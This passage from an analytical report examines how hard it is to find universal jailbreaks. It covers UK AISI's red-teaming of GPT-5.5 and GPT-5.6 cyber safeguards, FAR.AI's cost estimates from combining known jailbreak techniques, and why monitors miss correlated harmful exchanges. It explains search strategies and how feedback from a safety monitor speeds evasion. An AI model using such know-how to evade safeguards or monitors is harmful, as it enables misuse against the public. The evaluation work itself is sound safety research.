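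The function E(r) also shows why universality matters. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 60 days to find and then gets the model to answer every question. In a three-month attempt, the attacker has 30 days left to use it and makes as much progress as with narrow jailbreaks that take two days each. In a twelve-month attempt, the attacker has 300 days left, and the chance of success is 10%, compared with 4% using the narrow jailbreaks.

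### Where existence enters the calculation

None of these formulas contains a term for whether a jailbreak exists. A jailbreak affects the result only by reducing the time that attackers spend evading the safeguards. If nobody obtains it, E(r) and the number of successful attempts stay the same, and the estimate in the example remains 63 deaths a year.

The estimate rises as more attackers obtain the jailbreak. Suppose a fraction q of attackers get a universal jailbreak without effort and the rest carry on as before. The expected number of successes is then 0.09 + 0.18q, and the uplift passes the threshold when q reaches about 21%. The developer can therefore tolerate one attacker in ten having such a jailbreak, but not one in four. To apply this rule, the developer needs to know how many attackers have the jailbreak, which it can't infer just from knowing that one exists.

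### A universal jailbreak after release

Clymer and colleagues also asked how quickly a developer would have to react if its safeguards suddenly failed. They set a limit of one month, which they call arbitrary, for correcting a deployment and tested it with a simulation.

The simulation starts attempts at random dates and then releases a universal jailbreak on a chosen day. Until then, each attacker progresses at the slow rate that the safeguards allow. On the day of the jailbreak, the program looks up how long an attacker with an unguarded assistant would have needed to get equally far, and the attacker continues from that point at the faster rate. The program counts the expected successes each day and converts them into an annual rate. (The printed pseudo-code appears to count progress before the jailbreak twice, which would overstate the risk.)

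With the example parameters, the risk took three months to pass the threshold T after the jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that restored its safeguards within a month, or restricted access to the assistant if it could not, would therefore have kept the risk below T.

With the illustrative numbers, expected deaths rise the longer a jailbreak stays open. Attackers spend a total of 27 months a year on their attempts, so on average 2.25 attempts are under way at once. An open jailbreak raises each attacker's progress from 0.33 to 1 percentage point a month. Each month it stays open therefore adds about 0.015 expected successes, or 15 expected deaths. One open jailbreak in a year brings the total to 78 expected deaths if the developer fixes it in a month, and to 108 if the fix takes three months.

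This calculation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try. But news of a working universal jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise try, or persuade existing attackers to persist longer. The calculation also assumes that attackers gain nothing by asking for more than a fixed number of answers a day. If they could collect three months' worth of answers in a weekend, even a repair that takes one month would come too late. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the daily number high enough to cover any stage of the project, but say their case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm. They leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

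### Do testers behave like attackers?

The hours a red team spends are useful for estimating misuse risk only if real attackers would need at least as long. Clymer and colleagues try to ensure this by hiring testers for their skill at evading safeguards and giving them at least the resources a novice would have. Contractors receive a wage and a bonus for success, and the developer drops those who perform much worse than the others. Members of the public earn money only when they get the model to fulfil a request. No tester should own shares in the developer, since a successful attack could delay a profitable release.

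They also let testers submit answers repeatedly and see each score, an advantage a real novice lacks. One harder version of the test withholds the expected answer and penalises mistakes, while an easier one tells testers what the answer should contain. The chosen version falls between these, with no penalties but a limit on how often testers can submit.

These arrangements make a typical tester stronger than a typical novice, but the first person to break the safeguards may be neither. Suppose that anyone who tries has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of everyone else. A team of 20 then has a 2% chance of finding one, whereas at least one of 5,000 hobbyists will almost certainly find one and may post it where novices can see it. The paper acknowledges that far more people can look for jailbreaks after release, and proposes to keep testing, with the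 help of a bug bounty, for as long as the model is available.

Jailbreaking skill may also be the wrong basis for matching red-teamers to attackers. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that "orchestration", rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. The finding covers only cyberattacks and only people whom Anthropic caught, but it suggests that a red team of expert jailbreakers could still be a poor guide to what a well-organised attacker would do.

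The recorded hours may also be inaccurate, because participants in the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported their own development time. An error of a few hours hardly matters for a threshold of several months, but it could matter when a developer compares two systems. Most red-team results also lack many of the inputs to the uplift model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears, and points out that they rarely measure what the same people could have done with a web search.

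### Guesses about attackers

The red team supplies only one of the seven quantities. The others depend largely on expert judgement, and errors in some of them change the result proportionally. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the example's estimate rises from 63 deaths to 630, even if the developer measured its safeguards carefully.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how uncertain estimates of misuse risk can be. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, gave a central estimate of 0.15% for the current annual probability that a lone attacker would start an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI systems passed two specified levels of capability and developers added no further protection, his estimate rose to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, almost a 90-fold difference.

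Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is somewhat reassuring about the method, but they were all judging an event with almost no history. A developer with a threshold of 0.5% annual probability could not tell from Righetti's range whether the more capable systems were above or below it.

Records of actual misuse fill only part of the gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Such cases can show how attackers work, but not how many people tried, how long they persisted or how many went unnoticed. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it could not tell how much its models would help attackers, partly because of the attackers' characteristics and skill.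 It added that experts disagree about the importance of practical know-how that is hard to get from text.

### When the measurements go out of date

A red team's estimate can become obsolete within hours if someone posts a jailbreak technique online. The original figure is still correct for the effort needed to discover the technique, but E(r) should reflect the much smaller effort needed to copy it.

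Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might. The hypothetical developer also buys any jailbreak that a novice could afford. If the testers obtain a new technique as easily as attackers do, the estimated effort falls and the developer has to respond. This is why they prefer continuous testing to occasional tests, which require the developer to guess how the safeguards will hold up in between. The search would not catch a jailbreak shared privately among people the testers never meet.

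The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying switched on. It supports this claim with the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no biological classifiers on contractors' conversations for eleven months, a gap that did not require an outsider. The time needed to evade the classifiers was zero for that traffic, and no amount of red-teaming on the protected system would have revealed the gap.

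### How far the answer depends on the model

The same red-team results can produce quite different estimates of risk, because the estimates also depend on how success grows with time, which the red team cannot determine. In the example, success grows in proportion to time, so making progress three times slower cuts expected successes to a third. If success instead grew with the square of time, as it might in a project whose steps build on one another, the same slowdown would cut them to a ninth.

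The uplift model also assumes that attackers make the same requests whether or not the assistant has safeguards, and that they never give up on the assistant. If each request in the example took 14 extra days, the assistant with safeguards would appear to save nine lives a year by wasting attackers' time. Real attackers would go back to the internet or try another AI model, so a cautious developer should count any such saving as zero.

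The choice of baseline also matters. R(none) is the risk without this assistant, but rival assistants may still be available. Timm and colleagues warn that people blocked by one model could look for another. If the baseline includes rivals, every developer could pass its own test while the total risk stayed high. In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic tried to cover both possibilities by applying its rating both to the risk its models added to that from other developers' systems and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

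Clymer and colleagues concede most of this. They call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can replace them with cautious ones. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none. But the model multiplies cautious estimates together, so if a developer doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, its estimate of the harm from assisted attacks is eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

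The strongest reason to use the model anyway is that it requires a developer to state its guesses. A critic who thinks there will be 50 attempts a year can enter that number and see whether the decision changes. The critic can't do this with Anthropic's forecast of one day in five to ten.

### Has anyone used it?

As of October 2026, no developer or government institute appears to have published a safety case of this kind for a released model. When AISI introduced the paper in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it called the approach one possible pathway and expected developers to adapt it to their own circumstances, but it did not name any developer that had done so.

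Anthropic has come closest with its February 2026 Risk Report, which contains several of the same elements, including a threat model, a continuous bounty and a search for jailbreaks on black markets. The report also cites Righetti's analysis as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack. But like Anthropic's 2025 report, it states its conclusion in words and doesn't estimate the number of attempts or successes. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the August 2026 report formalised the company's model of misalignment risk but remained less formal about chemical and biological weapons.

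Researchers have made more progress on measuring effort. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) expresses jailbreak risk as a function of the computing power an attacker uses. A developer could convert these figures into an estimate of E(r), but would still need the other six quantities to work out how many attacks its safeguards prevent.

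## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, 2026: released after testers found universal jailbreaks

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, after UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in the cyber safeguards of both. Skilled testers found them within hours, whereas Anthropic's case for Opus 4 depended on such jailbreaks being hard to find. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but AISI could not confirm that the changes to GPT-5.5 worked, and it expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to reveal similar jailbreaks.

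### Biology in 2025

UK AISI had been looking for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and the August release of GPT-5. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

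AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. One set of weaknesses in the product's configuration let harmful content pass in or out without triggering moderation. AISI also found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors, which OpenAI used to test whether later versions had improved.

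AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and AISI set off a large number of moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing the jailbreak.

The testers never stopped finding jailbreaks, and OpenAI did not wait for them to stop before either release. It described the collaboration as continuous and not tied to a particular launch. The 2025 work did produce evidence that repairs were making jailbreaks harder to find, but the published accounts of the cyber tests a year later include no such evidence.

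### Six hours for GPT-5.5

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it found one technique that obtained prohibited content for every malicious request OpenAI supplied. The technique also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), expert red-teamers took six hours to develop it. The card does not state how much inside information they had.

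The jailbreak mattered because the model was good at attacking computers. AISI called GPT-5.5 the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish, though the model failed a separate simulated attack on an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's caution that such tests do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can obtain. A working universal jailbreak makes that caveat less reassuring, because an ordinary user could use it to get what the safeguards withhold.

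OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and gave AISI a version to check, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final safeguards. OpenAI placed the problem in the version it gave AISI. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* placed it in the deployed version, which would mean the public product may have been misconfigured. In OpenAI's account, the fault left the public product untested by AISI but did not necessarily weaken it. OpenAI was in a better position to know, but it also had more reason to prefer the milder account.

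OpenAI also ran separate red-teaming campaigns with outside experts and reported that the launch configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified from them. That statement doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak, about which OpenAI wrote only that it had made several updates. The public record therefore doesn't show whether AISI's jailbreak, which took six hours to develop, still worked on the day of release. Retesting a known attack should take much less time than developing one, so a developer that required outside confirmation could probably have given the testers a corrected version and waited for the result.

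### Every round for GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper and Luna is the fastest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and that OpenAI improved the system between rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to the launch.

It often developed these jailbreaks within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks on its own, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. The jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive skill. This removes a common reason for discounting jailbreaks, that many make the model worse at the task.

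OpenAI did not publish how many rounds there were, how long each jailbreak took or what changed between rounds. By late October 2026, AISI's blog had no post devoted to these tests, so the public account comes mainly from the company whose product was being tested. But OpenAI is unlikely to have exaggerated AISI's success, since the summary is unflattering to OpenAI.

Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for universal jailbreaks, starting on 3 June. OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated all their findings before launch. It was more cautious about the findings of AISI, a government tester, writing that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. OpenAI added, in the document announcing the release, that AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

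### What privileged access does to the hours

AISI had information about GPT-5.6 that a customer would not have. It could read the reasoning of the safety monitor, the slower model that decides whether a response is too dangerous to show. It also had the exact wording of the policy the monitor applied, and it saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The private testers received much of the same help, through a connection that behaved like the public product.

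This kind of feedback can greatly shorten a search. Someone opening a four-digit combination lock by trial and error may need 10,000 attempts. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, 40 attempts are enough, because they can find each digit separately. AISI could similarly see whether a failed attempt had come close and why the monitor had flagged it. An ordinary attacker sees only a refusal or an interrupted answer and has to guess the reason.

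AISI's times are therefore likely to be shorter than an equally skilled outsider would need, but OpenAI has not published how much shorter. If working without privileged access takes ten times as long, a jailbreak that took AISI six hours would take an outsider 60, close to the average of 50 hours that successful participants spent in Anthropic's chemical weapons challenge. If it takes a hundred times as long, the outsider would need 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. A determined criminal group could easily spend 60 hours and might still spend 600, but most novices would give up much sooner.

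Outsiders also have some advantages. Many of them can search at once, for as long as the model is on sale. OpenAI noted that its regular red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques over many launches, and attackers can do the same. Someone who copies a jailbreak that another person has posted doesn't need privileged access.

The multiplier could be measured by giving two equally skilled teams the same model, one with AISI's access and the other with a customer account that OpenAI could ban. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for either model. Timm and colleagues' dollar estimates of search cost also cover GPT-5.6 Sol.

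### 700,000 hours of automated search

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. Each of these hours is the work that an A100, an Nvidia chip for AI, does in an hour. The searches would take one chip about 80 years, or 10,000 chips just under three days.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to see whether the technique transferred from one task to another and whether it reduced the model's skill. An attack counted as a success only if it got past all the safeguards and the model solved the task, which could involve hundreds of interactions with software tools.

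| Condition | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the safeguards in early internal testing | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak reduced the model's ability by only 0.6 percentage points. The early safeguards stopped it on most tasks, but it still had about an eighth of the success it could have had without them. After the repairs, it no longer worked.

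These results are useful because they measure what an attacker could accomplish, not just whether the model produced a forbidden sentence. But the final 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI had already worked to stop, so it does not show how well the safeguards would resist a modified version of it.

OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of automated search are also weaker evidence of thoroughness than they seem. AISI's red-teamers kept finding universal jailbreaks, often in hours, which should have been hard if the search had been thorough. They had privileged access and may have used quite different methods, so the two efforts are not directly comparable. Still, AISI's results show that even a search this large missed some universal jailbreaks.

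### Do repairs close the next jailbreak too?

OpenAI reproduced each reported jailbreak, changed the safeguards and tested them again. It planned to continue automated red-teaming after launch and had a team ready to respond to new reports. One objection to this approach is that if similar jailbreaks remain, as AISI expected, an attacker can use one of those.

How much a repair helps depends on how many related techniques it blocks. Suppose 50 techniques work and AISI needs six hours on average to find one. OpenAI then makes five repairs, each for a different reported technique. If each repair blocks only the reported technique, 45 still work, and the average search time rises to 6 × 50/45 hours, or about 6 hours and 40 minutes. If each repair also blocks nine similar techniques, none of the 50 still work.

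There is some evidence that repairs can generalise. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, training a classifier on variations of older attacks also made later ones far less successful. In AISI's biology tests, attacks became harder to develop as OpenAI strengthened its system.

The evidence on the 2026 cyber safeguards is less encouraging. If OpenAI's repairs had been closing whole families of jailbreaks, AISI should have needed longer in each successive round and might eventually have failed. It succeeded in every round before launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether jailbreaks were getting harder to find without the times for individual rounds, but "often developed within hours" does not suggest a large change.

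Repairing a private jailbreak also does less immediate good than repairing a public one. Attackers did not have the jailbreaks AISI reported in confidence, so fixing them protects the public only to the extent that attackers would have found them or similar ones. That seems likely for simple weaknesses, which many people would stumble on, and less likely for those AISI found by reading the monitor's reasoning. Repairs are most valuable after release, when a technique is spreading and OpenAI can stop thousands of people from copying it.

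### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI judged both releases under its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that significantly increases an existing risk of such harm reaches the High capability threshold, and OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

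Under the framework, OpenAI can address each plausible route to severe harm with one or more of three claims about malicious users. The table compares the framework's suggested evidence for each claim with what OpenAI published about GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards.

| Claim | Suggested evidence | Published result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help | Red-team success per resources spent, jailbreak bounties, how common jailbreaks have been in past deployments | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
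| Usage monitoring: OpenAI stops or catches misuse before it causes unacceptable harm | Detection rates, speed of enforcement, time to repair a known jailbreak, success in creating accounts undetected | The live system detected 80.6% of high-risk items in a hard test set |
| Trust-based access: the people who get access will not misuse it | Gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring | Verified users can get sensitive help that OpenAI withholds from the public |

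"Success per resources" is a sensible measure of findability because it compares what red-teamers achieve with the time, money or computing power they use. For GPT-5.5, AISI found one universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but does not state one for this measure, so readers cannot check whether six hours was a pass or a failure.

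A universal jailbreak also doesn't automatically lead to rejection, because OpenAI can rely on monitoring or access rules where robustness fails. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected to the same flexibility in the framework's treatment of misaligned models, where an unspecified subset of the suggested evidence would be enough. OpenAI likewise described its examples for misuse as illustrative, not as a checklist. It can therefore choose evidence that suits the threat, but it can also rely on whichever evidence happens to be favourable.

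OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, considering the model's capability, the threat, the safeguards and the risk from other companies' models. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. For GPT-5.6, the group received a confidential report with more detail than the public card, so the decision may have rested partly on evidence that outsiders have not seen.

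OpenAI has since started to change this policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model breached another company's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the new processes. Neither change applied to the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

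### A chain with barriers along it

OpenAI's main argument for tolerating imperfect safeguards was that severe harm requires many successful steps. It named three cyber scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a vulnerability in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. In each, the attackers it considered lack some of the skill, staff, equipment or money they need. OpenAI placed barriers at several points so completing one step would not be enough.

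OpenAI therefore focused on universal jailbreaks and worried less about those that work on a single task. It expected a serious cyber operation to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange required a new jailbreak, the company wrote, the effort required of the attacker would rise exponentially.

That is true only if a failure ends the attempt, so OpenAI's argument depends on account enforcement to penalize failures. If attackers can try again and each exchange takes an hour to jailbreak, 100 exchanges take 100 hours, and the time rises in proportion to the number of exchanges. If each jailbreak instead works 90% of the time and a single failure gets the attacker banned, the chance of completing 100 exchanges is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

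A universal jailbreak undermines the argument in either case. The live monitoring system missed 19.4% of the high-risk cyber items in OpenAI's test set. If it missed harmful exchanges independently at that rate, five in a row would slip through about once in 3,600 attempts. A jailbreak that reliably deceives the monitor makes the misses happen together, so all five get through. AISI's results on long tasks suggest that this can happen in practice. (OpenAI built the test set from difficult and borderline cases, so the percentage is not an estimate of what the monitor misses in ordinary use.)

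A prompt cannot remove the remaining barriers. Investigators can review an account's activity over several days and ban it, and the target's own defences may hold. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and produce parts of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests they could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. Even with a perfect jailbreak, an attacker would still need the skill to complete such an attack.

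This is less reassuring for poorly defended targets. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were significantly better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, potentially at scale against such systems. It also designed its safeguards to hinder small groups that attack large numbers of these systems indiscriminately. Such groups could do a great deal of damage without completing every step needed for a banking catastrophe or meeting the framework's definition of severe harm.

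### Which reason carried the decision

OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 and did not rank them. The published evidence supports some of them much better than others.

OpenAI accepted that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and its stated aim was to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" discovering them. But in the most relevant tests, finding one took six hours for GPT-5.5 and "often" took hours for GPT-5.6. OpenAI could argue that the testers' privileged access made these times misleadingly low, and it was probably right. Without a measurement of the time and effort an outsider would need, however, this was an assumption and could not have settled the decision to release.

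Repairing jailbreaks had a more visible effect. OpenAI worked on every reported jailbreak before launching GPT-5.6, and it said its cyber safeguards for Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It accepted that the safeguards would obstruct some legitimate users, who could retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI might well have refused to launch a model with a known, unrepaired universal jailbreak. But it released GPT-5.5 without requiring AISI to confirm the repair, and it released GPT-5.6 while AISI was still finding new universal jailbreaks.

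Monitoring could make up for jailbreaks that remain. The biology tests of 2025 supported this, because developing an attack triggered many flags. OpenAI did not report how many flags AISI triggered while attacking the cyber safeguards in 2026, or whether bans were active during those tests. If an attacker can find a universal jailbreak in a few hours with few visible failures, OpenAI has much less time to notice the search. It might still catch the attacker later, while the jailbreak is in use.

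OpenAI's remaining reason was the benefit to defenders. It believed that the models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that broad access to skills useful for both defense and attack was currently a net benefit. It wanted defenders to strengthen their systems before offensive abilities improved. Unlike the other reasons, this one does not depend on the safeguards resisting every skilled attacker.

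It has a gap, however. A universal jailbreak unlocks functions that OpenAI withholds from the public, such as large-scale vulnerability research by agents. Verified defenders can already apply for access to more of those functions through Trusted Access for Cyber, so a jailbreak mostly helps people who would fail the checks. OpenAI could have limited the whole model to verified users, which would have kept part of the defensive benefit and made it harder for attackers to get access. When it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI argued that its access programme should not make the company decide centrally who may defend themselves. That is a reason for broad access, but OpenAI did not estimate how much protection the public gains from it or how much harm a jailbreak could add.

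OpenAI most plausibly released the models mainly because they were useful for defense and had limited ability to attack well-defended targets. It probably treated repair as a condition the safeguards had to meet before launch. If OpenAI had thought a jailbroken GPT-5.6 could cause one of its three disasters almost unaided, the several hours of expert work needed to jailbreak it would have been very little protection, and the company's own policy would have required more than it did for a High model. This is an inference, and the confidential safeguards report could contain stronger evidence about monitoring or the effort needed to find jailbreaks.

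The framework has no rule that a universal jailbreak stops a release, but it requires stronger measures when a model's capability reaches the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on such targets from a general instruction. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold and, as its *Path to Astra* explains, required stronger safeguards.

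## What it costs to find a universal jailbreak: measurements by FAR.AI and UK AISI

OpenAI did not publish how much time or money an ordinary customer would need to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, estimated the price of finding one for GPT-5.6 Sol and three rival models. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of the models and none on the other two, including Sol, although UK AISI's experts had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours.

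### How FAR.AI searched

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request and can work alone. The others strengthen the request, disguise it or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques can combine into more than 100 million attacks, so the team tested a sample of 1,500. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

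The team used only fixed attacks because testing so many attacks and requests adaptively would have cost too much. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, can be particularly effective against well-defended models.

The team tested attacks using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains. Half were technical questions that outside experts had vetted as having little legitimate use, and the other half were openly malicious. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

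An automated grader accepted an answer only if it was helpful, relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The team did not test whether the details were correct or would help a real attacker. The team argued that this limitation would not change the comparison much, because the models differed so widely.

### What the search found

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
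|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of finding the first one in a domain, excluding biology | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

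FAR.AI calculated the widely quoted average prices of $58 and $278 per jailbreak by dividing its spending on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. They do not apply to the expert-guided attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives a price of $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards, apparently calculated the same way.

An average of this kind suits someone who wants dozens of jailbreaks, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, discards the weak ones quickly and tests the promising ones on about 100 requests. After also allowing for the fact that many of the jailbreaks are variations on the same idea, they estimated that breaking Grok's cyber safeguards would cost $206 instead of $24.

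FAR.AI says prices varied "over a hundredfold", but it compares Grok's simple average with a minimum from the second method. If we use the second method for every model, the two strong models still cost at least 69 to 139 times as much as Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini.

These prices cover only what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit pays the developer to use the model. They leave out wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts. Someone starting from nothing would pay more, although FAR.AI says that anyone could find the building blocks of some of these jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

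Biology was an exception. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models. Expert-guided attacks found ten on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

Control tests without any jailbreak suggest why. Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biological requests before Gemini generated an answer, but none of the cyber requests. Grok's system blocked more than 80% of the biological requests and none of the cyber requests. Both companies had apparently put a filter in front of the model for biology and relied on the model's own refusals for cyberattacks. Anthropic's system blocked every request in every domain.

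FAR.AI's grader may also have made biology look safer than it is. People checked 600 of its decisions and found that it had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every attack, even an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because the grader found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but it may have overlooked others.

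### What zero out of a thousand rules out

FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 and Sol limits how common universal jailbreaks can be among the attacks its program could assemble. If a share p of those attacks are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random attacks include none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%.

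This is an example of the statistical rule of three. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. The rate could still be above zero, and with more than 100 million possible attacks, a rate just below 0.3% would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The limit is weaker for any particular kind of attack. FAR.AI divided the random attacks about equally among the 23 techniques that carry the request, so it tried each in about 43 combinations. Zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%. The test could therefore have missed a serious weakness to one of the techniques.

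The 500 expert-guided attacks do not lower the limit from 3/1,000 to 3/1,500, because the red-teamer did not choose them at random. But these attacks failed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and worked very often on Grok and Gemini, so Anthropic and OpenAI have clearly defended against methods that an experienced person would try first.

If the grader misses 24% of successes on every attack, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The 0.3% limit would then apply only to attacks that almost never fail, and a technique that worked on 85% of requests could have gone uncounted. The error rate might also be different for the two strong models. The check included 200 responses from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a successful jailbreak, so nobody could measure how often the grader misses one on those models.

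FAR.AI used the same statistics to calculate the figure of $14,200, which is what an attacker would spend on average if the success rate were at the upper limit of about 0.3%. FAR.AI did not spend this much on each model. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but a lucky attacker could spend less. At a success rate of 0.3%, half of all attackers would find a universal jailbreak within 231 attempts, for less than $9,900, and one in ten would find one within 35 attempts, for about $1,500.

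The figure also reflects the size of the test more than the models. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The figure therefore cannot show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol, or whether either has better biological safeguards than Grok.

These results apply only to jailbreaks in the sample. A random search among 100 million combinations drawn from 67 known techniques cannot find an attack that uses any other technique or that works by adapting to the model's responses.

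### The same safeguards and a different searcher

UK AISI's results show how much the method matters. AISI's testers adapted their attacks as they went and could see the safety monitor's reasoning, and they found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. FAR.AI's program got no feedback and found none. Repairs may explain some of the difference, since AISI attacked pre-launch versions while FAR.AI tested the public product in mid-July. But AISI expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, so repairs probably don't explain all of it.

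AISI also developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, while FAR.AI found none in any domain with 1,500 attacks. A claim that a universal jailbreak is "hard to find" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is looking, with what access and by what method.

Hiring an expert may be cheaper than running FAR.AI's program. At $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's work costs $1,200. An outsider without AISI's inside information might need ten times as long, which would cost $12,000, still less than FAR.AI's minimum price of $14,200. The hourly rate and the multiplier are guesses, but they show that this minimum applies only to FAR.AI's way of searching.

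Skill made a large difference even within FAR.AI's own test. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer used the same building blocks as the program and did not tailor the attacks to either model, but knew which techniques tend to work and left out the rest.

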